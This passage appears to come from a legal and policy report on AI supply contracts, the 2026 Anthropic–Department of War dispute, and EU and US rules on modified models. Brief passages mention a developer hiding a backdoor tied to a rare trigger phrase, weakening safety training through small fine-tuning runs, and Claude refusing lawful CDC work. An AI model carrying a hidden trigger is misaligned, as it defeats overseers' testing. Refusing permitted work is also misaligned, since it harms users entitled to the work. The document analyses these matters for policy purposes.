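A hospital could face the same problem if a competitor of the developer bought the hospital's software firm. A useful ninth clause would require the firm to give notice of any change of ownership and name the suppliers that could then cancel.

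### Who can enforce the terms

Enforcing a term requires knowledge of the breach, a contract with whoever committed it, and a remedy worth using. In the hospital's supply chain, these are often split between different organisations.

| Breach | Who could notice | Whose contract covers it | Practical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient misuses the assistant | Whoever monitors the conversations | Hospital, through its website terms | Block the patient's account |
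| The firm bypasses a safeguard | Developer or host | Developer or host, whichever supplies the firm | Suspend the firm |
| The firm changes the model without approval | Hospital, if it runs tests | Hospital | Withhold payment or leave |
| A customer trains a competing model on the answers | Developer, with difficulty | Developer | End the contract |
| A company ignores an open-weight licence | Often nobody | Whoever holds the rights to the model | Demand that it stop, then sue |

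Whoever runs the servers can detect violations most easily, but even they can rarely tell from a message whether it breaks a rule. A request to summarise a thousand documents could come from a lawyer or from somebody building training data for a competing model. With open weights, the developer sees no messages. Jewitt and colleagues could search public code, but a company that runs a model privately leaves nothing for outsiders to scan.

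Lawsuits are a poor remedy for most of these breaches. OpenAI's standard agreement requires the two sides to try to settle a dispute informally for sixty days and then go to binding arbitration. The hospital usually couldn't bring a claim under that agreement because it never signed it. It would have to claim against the software firm, which could then claim against OpenAI up to the cap.

Suspension is much faster, which makes it the developer's strongest remedy while the developer controls access, but it is also crude. If the software firm bypassed a filter for one careless client, OpenAI could suspend the firm's account, which would cut off every hospital the firm serves. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to keep a suspension narrow in a security emergency, but the hospitals have no contract with OpenAI that would let them enforce that promise.

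The threat of closing an account also works best against customers with no alternative. A firm that has built everything around one developer's model will take a warning seriously. Cursor was less dependent, because it had several other suppliers and a new owner with its own models. A customer determined to misuse a model can switch to one with open weights, where the developer has no account to close.

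## Can a developer restrict how a government uses a delivered model?

A government buys AI under contract, much as a hospital does, but it also has legal powers over a supplier that refuses its terms. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, used such powers to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that kill without a human decision). Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

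### The two prohibitions

Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and found almost all of it undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began to use Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, on platforms that other companies run. Those companies agreed to a looser usage policy than Anthropic's commercial one. By January 2026 the policy allowed the Department to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

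At first, the Department did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause that allowed the Department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand policy by issuing a memorandum that directed the Department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract to buy AI services. The memorandum does not by itself bind civilian agencies.

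From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested at a meeting on 4 December that the Department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a prohibition. They probably meant this as a concession, but Michael later cited it as evidence that Anthropic wanted to approve military operations. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy.

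Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Department's many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

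### The removal of Claude

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Department and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He also ordered companies doing business with the military to do no business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decisions on 3 March under two separate laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

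Civilian agencies moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, and the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if they stayed in place.

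On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic and one of the two designations. Anthropic had to challenge the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on 8 April to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in military purchasing during an active conflict.

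It is unclear how many contracts Anthropic lost. The Clearinghouse says the Department cancelled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. Meanwhile, news reports in April said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

### Contract, training and access

The parties disputed three kinds of control over Claude: the terms of the contract, the refusals that Anthropic trains into the model, and technical access to the model after delivery. They often argued as if these were the same thing.

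The two prohibitions were only contract terms. The district court found that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means and could not directly see how the Department used Claude. If an analyst had used the model for mass surveillance, the company would have had to learn about it from a contractor, a leak or the news.

In January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might cut the military off. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account of the ruling by the small news site Bot Mutiny, notes that media reports in the appeal record connect the episode with Palantir, a defence software company, and with the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei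 told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The Department counted the question against Anthropic, but a developer that can't see how a customer uses its model has to ask to find out whether its terms are being followed.

Trained refusals are built into a model's weights, so they still work where the developer cannot see how the model is used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside partners to fix this, and the record contains no evidence that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious. The case shows that a developer's training choices can interfere with a government's lawful work even when the developer has not breached a contract or used secret access.

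The third kind of control, technical access, was the Department's main worry at first. Michael's assessment warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The district court found otherwise:

- Anthropic only provides the model to the Department or its main contractor. It cannot access, alter or shut down the model after that.
- Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene.
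- A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model and supply it whole.
- The Department and the cloud providers test each new model before the Department approves it for use. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

The evidence for these findings came from Anthropic's own executives, so an outsider might want more. The government had the opportunity to contradict it but offered no evidence against it. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during an operation. By 24 March Michael had dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk in new versions. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

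### The next version

The fear of a kill switch was therefore mistaken, at least on this evidence, but the concern about new versions is harder to dismiss. Even if Claude Gov stays the same after delivery, the Department will want a better model within months, and Anthropic decides how to train it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer at the appeal hearing in May that it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the present model or the one the Department would need in three months. Katsas wrote in the appeal ruling that the Department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

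Lin answered that the Department decides when to install a new model and tests it first. The government gave her no evidence that the tests were inadequate. It could have made a better argument, because testers can miss rare faults even when nobody has hidden them, and a developer that wanted to hide one could tie it to a phrase no tester would think of.

This applies to every supplier, which is a problem for the Department. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found it strange to infer that a company would turn to secret sabotage after openly arguing for its terms for months and offering to help with its own replacement. That seems right, since a company planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract without objecting.

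The risk also exists without any deception by the developer, and the Department's case is stronger there. Anthropic might train the next Claude to be more cautious about weapons, announce the change, and still leave the Department with a tool that refuses a task the old one performed. Testing would probably reveal such a common refusal, and the Department could keep the old model for a while. But the supplier's views would then have forced it to choose between a weaker model and one that refuses more tasks.

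### Two laws and two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department of War in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, while Lin's concerns an older military purchasing provision, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code.

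| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert hostile acts | No |
| Why the Department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
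| Notice to Anthropic | The Department should have heard the company first | The Department could hear it afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

Most of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 uses the word "adversary", and the district court held that a supplier does not become one by asking questions or insisting on its terms. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with that conclusion but considered the 2018 Act broader. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but it read the Act's definition as one that "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

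The two courts also disagreed about how careful the Department had to be. Section 3252 required Hegseth to decide that no milder measure was reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted that none was available but did not say which ones he had considered. The Department's own rules also require a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. Lin noted that the Department could have used its ordinary powers to stop buying from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that Hegseth had made "a clean break" and avoided the delay of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

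The D.C. Circuit thought any mistake in giving Anthropic notice was harmless, because the Department sent it the supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change the decision. Lin thought the timing mattered because the Department had misunderstood how Claude works, and Anthropic could have corrected the misunderstanding before the decision.

The courts' disagreement about free speech is the only one that different wording can't explain, because both courts considered much the same events. Lin relied heavily on what officials wrote at the time. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his assessment that the risk had grown when the company became hostile "through the press". The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion.

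Lin's account fits the documents better than the majority's. Government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever rights the contract gave the Department. If so, signing would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation. The ultimatum does support the majority, since it was about a contract term and not about anything Amodei had published. Neither court needed to show that the designation had a single motive.

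Lin also struck down the order that barred military contractors from any dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for that order. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she blocked the government-wide ban as well. Together, the rulings let the Department keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply, while civilian agencies may use it. Defence contractors may also use Claude for unrelated work. Neither ruling requires the Department to accept Anthropic's restrictions or Anthropic to sell without them.

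### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing. In her dissent, as Bot Mutiny recounts, she argued that "manipulate" in the 2018 Act means a deliberate and deceptive act, because it appears beside phrases such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, the word does not cover a supplier that openly states its restrictions and then enforces them.

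She added that if the company that replaces Anthropic later objects to one of the Secretary's demands, it will have to give way or risk the same label. The majority's definition does seem broad. Most software companies change their products and restrict how customers may use them, so a Secretary who found the result dangerous could apply the Act to many of them.

CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind.

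On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing might not change the result.

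### What a buyer needs

The best argument for the Department is that a military needs to know the limits of its tools in advance. Commanders build plans around their equipment and can't stop to ask the developer whether a task is allowed. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an over-restricted model could shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail.

Contract terms can cause a milder form of the same problem. "Mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" have clear central cases but vague boundaries. For example, a defence system that fires automatically at an approaching aircraft may or may not count as autonomous warfare. If the Department and Anthropic disagreed, the Department could lose its supplier over a use it had thought was permitted. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticises Lin for giving too little weight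 to this uncertainty. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company selling a critical system while reserving control over lawful military uses. He is not neutral, since he filed a brief supporting the Department, but the distinction is fair.

Hegseth made a democratic argument against such restrictions, writing that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Unlike Amodei, officials answer to Congress, the courts and voters for how they use force. A successor to Amodei might also want restrictions that are much harder to defend.

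Still, the Department had worked under both prohibitions for about two years, and the record contains no complaint about supply chain risk from that time. An "any lawful use" clause also makes only the contract predictable, and a model that misidentifies targets will still do so under it.

### What a supplier knows

Anthropic's best argument starts from that last point. A developer has trained and tested its model, so it knows many of the ways the model fails. Amodei told Michael in January that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the Department ran its operations. Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. A use can be legal even if the product can't perform it safely. OpenAI makes a similar judgement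 when it tells ordinary customers that its services are not meant for diagnosing illness.

The reliability argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer is a factual question that tests can help answer, and the objection should weaken as models improve. Anthropic also raised a technical worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But its main point was that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. That may well be true, but it is a political judgement. An AI company has no special authority to make that judgement and can only decline to take part, as Anthropic did.

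The weapons dispute looks easier to settle by contract. The developer could list the military tasks for which its tests do not support using the model, along with the results, and the Department could agree to run its own tests before using a new version for any of them. Commanders would know the limits in advance, and the developer would not need to approve individual operations. This would not have satisfied Anthropic on surveillance, and it would work only if the Department took bad test results seriously.

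### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memorandum the same day, Amodei criticised the deal and called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". The news site The Information later published the memorandum, and the district court quotes it. Amodei was a competitor writing just after the break, so his opinion is poor evidence of how the layer works.

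How far a layer of this kind can restrict a government depends mainly on who runs it. A developer that runs the filters on its own servers can block a prohibited request as it arrives, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. If the Department or a contractor runs them, the developer has to rely on a promise it can't check, as Anthropic did. The monitor in Claude Gov was a safeguard of this second kind, since it recorded risk scores that its maker could not read.

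A developer that does run the filters could block a request that its contract allows, because Hegseth's January memorandum requires the "any lawful use" clause in all the Department's AI contracts. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 Act, the developer's good intentions would not help it avoid a designation. Blocking requests during an operation is also what the Department wrongly believed Anthropic could do. A developer that keeps technical control over its model may therefore be more exposed to a designation than one that hands the model over and relies on a contract.

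## When does changing a model make someone legally responsible for it?

Someone who changes a model after delivery can take on legal duties that would otherwise belong to the company that built it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has detailed rules on when this happens. It regulates AI systems separately from the general-purpose models inside them, and has a separate test for modifications to each. The hospital's software firm could therefore be responsible for the assistant it builds but not for the model it fine-tunes to build it.

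### Providers and deployers

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider. The provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

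In the hospital example, the AI company is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the assistant, and the hospital is the deployer. But a hospital that orders an assistant to its own specification and launches it under its own name has arguably had a system developed, so it could be the assistant's provider from the first day without having written any code.

The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a system can be high-risk because its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law requires an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible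 and put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements.

An assistant that reschedules appointments and repeats information from the hospital's leaflets is probably not high-risk. However, sorting emergency patients by urgency is on the list of high-risk uses, and software that recommends doses may well be a medical device.

### How a deployer becomes the provider

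AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the current text, lists three ways in which a deployer, distributor, importer or other outsider becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

1. They put their name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract can still allocate the duties differently between the companies.
2. They make a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
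3. They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Changing a system's purpose may involve no technical work. If the hospital's emergency department began using the assistant to rank waiting patients by urgency, the hospital could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights.

In Schnurr's example, a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general chatbot and has it rank job applicants clearly becomes a provider. It is less clear whether an employer becomes one when its staff ask a general office assistant to summarise CVs but do the ranking themselves. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. The rule also fits AI agents badly, because an agent pursuing a broader goal might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

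The original provider stops being the provider of the changed system but has to help the new provider comply. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended this rule to suppliers of AI models and introduced fines for breaching either duty. If the software firm turned its assistant into a high-risk system, it would therefore have a legal basis for demanding information it might otherwise have to negotiate for.

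The original provider can avoid the duty to help a new provider by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI's terms on diagnosis and treatment might meet this requirement for some medical uses. Schnurr points out that it is unclear what form such a restriction must take, whether technical safeguards must back it up, and whether the duty to make a written agreement still applies when there is one. If one sentence in the terms of service is enough, most developers will probably include it. A firm that ignored that sentence would then have all of a provider's duties but a weaker claim to the information it needs to fulfil them.

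### Substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change to a system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. The law then treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. Under the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, the provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

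The exception for planned changes matters most for systems that keep learning in use. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. This resembles the FDA's advance approval of changes to medical devices.

Schnurr tests the definition on a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs in shops.

| Change | Is it substantial? |
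|---|---|
| The shop also uses it to judge staff for promotion, adds attendance and performance data, and has it analyse videos | Probably, unless the first assessment covered this |
| The shop uses it for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| The shop retrains it on the latest year of applications | Unclear, since accuracy may shift between groups of people |
| The shop changes the scoring weights through the supplier's own settings | Unclear, even though no code or training data changes |
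| The supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one | Depends largely on what the first assessment planned for |

A provider can therefore reduce its later work by planning for a wide range of changes at the start. But a general statement that the model will change should not be enough, because changes have to stay within the limits set by the risk assessment. For the hospital's assistant, a useful plan would name the kind of update and the tests that the new version must pass.

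The definition works less well when several systems depend on each other. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set how sensitive its alarms are on the ward. The scoring system's supplier updates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may miss patients who are getting worse, even though neither supplier has clearly made a substantial modification.

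Many small updates can add up to the same problem. Schnurr wants to keep routine updates outside the rules so that companies are not afraid to improve their products, and suggests a periodic check for accumulated change as a possible safeguard. The paper appeared in a series whose supporters included Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies would benefit from a narrow definition, but the proposed check is sensible. Comparing each new version with the original, as the FDA requires, would be an easy way to do part of this check.

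### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a purpose on the list, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers the type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one copy before that date can keep selling identical copies. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

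The exemption gives a supplier a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged, even if a new version would be safer. A private hospital could still be using an unassessed system years later because its supplier did not want to pay for an assessment.

The Commission also has to explain how it will interpret these rules. It had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

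### The one-third test for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, mainly to document the model and summarise its training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks and secure it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain when a downstream developer takes on these duties.

A downstream developer becomes legally responsible for a model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission will generally presume such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission expects few current modifications to use that much.

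A downstream developer often can't find out how much computing went into the original model. If it can't estimate the amount either, it uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains.

Suppose a company trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. A firm that fine-tunes the model with 5 × 10²² operations has used one two-hundredth of the threshold, so the Commission would not presume that it has become a provider. The same amount of fine-tuning could exceed the threshold for a model trained with much less compute.

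| Original model | Threshold | Fine-tuning run as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ | 0.5% |
| Unknown computing, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.5% |
| Unknown computing, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 150% |

The last result is odd because the firm would come under the rules for modifying a weaker model of unknown origin, but not for applying the same training run to one of the most powerful models. There is some logic to this, since the run would change a small model more, but it means the test measures relative effort rather than danger.

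The Commission has also described the test in two ways. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the one-third figure in the Commission's guidelines is an "indicative criterion", so other evidence could show that a change is significant. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. A firm that used little computing to make a model much more dangerous could cite the FAQ in its defence, and a regulator could cite the guidelines.

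A downstream developer above the threshold has duties only for its own modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the developer has to notify the Commission. Orrick says the guidelines don't settle whether several smaller runs count together toward the threshold, and advises firms to keep a running total.

Below the threshold, it is not entirely clear who is responsible for the modified model. Orrick reads the guidelines as leaving the original provider responsible, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. Yet the Act does not require the modifier to tell the original provider what it has changed. Orrick therefore recommends that providers use contracts to require reports, documentation and audits. That can work for customers who fine-tune on the provider's servers, but a provider that publishes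 its weights may not know who has modified them. Strict terms could also disqualify its model from the lighter treatment that the Act gives to open-source models, although reasonable safety restrictions are allowed.

The threshold does not apply to the original provider's own changes. According to *EU Commission* (2025), another summary by the law firm Orrick, later training by that provider never creates a new model. The provider still has to keep its documentation up to date.

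### Does computing power track risk?

Small training runs can undo much of a model's safety training, as when Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on just 100 harmless examples. A common rule of thumb puts the computing for a training run at

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The model has 8 billion weights and was trained on each example five times. If an example averages 100 tokens, the run took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 50,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. The lowest fallback threshold is about 14 million times higher.

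The computing power used to change a model is a better guide to changes in its abilities than to changes in what it refuses to do, but it is imperfect even for abilities. Changes such as adding tools can make a model much more capable with little extra training. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, has called computing power an "imperfect proxy". *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a consultation reply that quotes the phrase, argues that directly testing a model's capabilities would be best, but accepts a computing threshold in the near term because it gives firms legal certainty.

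Williams and colleagues suggest that a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not include too many people. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but a firm can stop just short of the threshold. They also consider the alternatives:

- The type of change. A rule aimed at changes to safety features tracks some risks well, but it doesn't show how far the features have weakened.
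- The training data. A rule could target material on chemical or biological weapons, for example, but it is hard to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology.
- The change in ability. This is probably the best guide to some risks, but somebody has to test the finished model first.

The one-third test is easier to defend as a way of deciding who must document a model. Demanding a study of systemic risk from a firm that has trained a model on appointment letters would make little sense. But if that training makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, and the finished assistant is not high-risk, neither the model rules nor the high-risk rules clearly require the firm to check for the damage.

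### Compensation for harm

An injured patient can seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act's modification rules. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove that a company was careless.

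A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. But an AI assistant can keep changing after release, so the manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was within the "manufacturer's control".

A manufacturer has control in this sense over changes it makes itself and changes by others that it authorises or consents to. It also has control if it can supply updates, directly or through someone else. A software firm that can update the hospital's assistant therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that the assistant worked when it was delivered.

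Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. The directive uses product safety law's definition of a substantial modification where one exists. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. The directive sets no minimum amount of computing, so a training run on 100 examples could qualify as a substantial modification.

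The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. Someone who replaces a car's brakes can easily prove this if the defect is in the engine. It will be much harder to prove for a fine-tuned model, because training on one subject can change the model's answers on others.

How the firm obtained the model also matters. If the firm fine-tunes it through the developer's service, the developer has presumably consented to the change, which puts the change within the developer's control. With open weights, the developer has granted a general licence to modify the model but does not know about the particular change. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another product merely by making it technically possible. A licence goes further, and courts may have to decide whether it amounts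 to consent. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt from the directive.

Companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to the injured person under the directive. The cap in OpenAI's standard agreement would therefore not reduce a European patient's claim, though it could still affect how OpenAI and the software firm divide the cost. The patient faces a harder problem because the directive does not count mere information as a product. A company might argue that a wrong fasting time is bad information and not a defect in its software. That argument seems weak for an assistant sold to give patients instructions, but courts may well have to consider it.

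### American state laws and British privacy rules

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, concerns catastrophic risks from the largest models. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A downstream developer is covered only if its own training exceeds that amount, which is 2,000 times the computation used for fine-tuning in the EU example.

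In one respect, California is stricter than the EU about changes made by the original developer. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for substantial modification, so the developer has some freedom to decide that an update is too small to report.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 specifically covered models made by distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger one's outputs. The provision would have captured a cheap way of reproducing dangerous abilities that a rule based on the size of the training run could miss. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer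 to California's law.

Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, addressed discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. It counted anyone who "intentionally and substantially" modified an AI system as a developer if the change created a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. This definition fits the harm better than a computing threshold does, but a firm has to study the system before it can know whether the law applies. Colorado postponed the law before it took effect, so the 2024 wording may not reflect what a firm there has to do now.

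Under British data protection law, the company that decides why and how to process personal data is the controller and is responsible for that processing, while a processor acts on the controller's instructions. In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, took the view that these roles depend on who actually controls each activity, whatever the contract says. Developers and deployers can also be joint controllers.

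A software firm that fine-tunes a model on patients' letters solely for a hospital, and on the hospital's instructions, may be a processor. If the firm also uses the letters to improve a product for other clients, it is pursuing a purpose it chose itself, which makes it a controller for that use. The size of the training run does not affect which role the firm has.

### Options for regulating downstream developers

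Williams and colleagues compare three ways governments could try to reduce the risks of modified models: voluntary guidance alongside ordinary liability law, duties on the original developer, and direct duties on whoever modifies the model. Governments can combine these approaches.

Guidance is the lightest option. It could advise downstream developers to choose models that come with technical documentation and a way to report incidents, to update the documentation after each change, and to investigate if a change seems to have made the model more dangerous. But a careless firm can ignore guidance. Liability gives that firm a financial reason to pay attention, but it applies only after someone has been harmed, and the victim may struggle to prove what went wrong inside the model.

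Duties on the original developer have the advantage of small numbers. A regulator can supervise a few large companies much more easily than thousands of their customers. The duties could include:

- testing how likely modifications would affect the model, and leaving a safety margin for them
- checking who wants to fine-tune it, much as EU law makes sellers of explosive ingredients verify their buyers
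- watching for prohibited changes and cutting off customers who make them

But the developer can't foresee every change, and most of these duties make little sense once it has published the weights. The duties could also encourage developers to monitor their customers intrusively or ban useful modifications to protect themselves.

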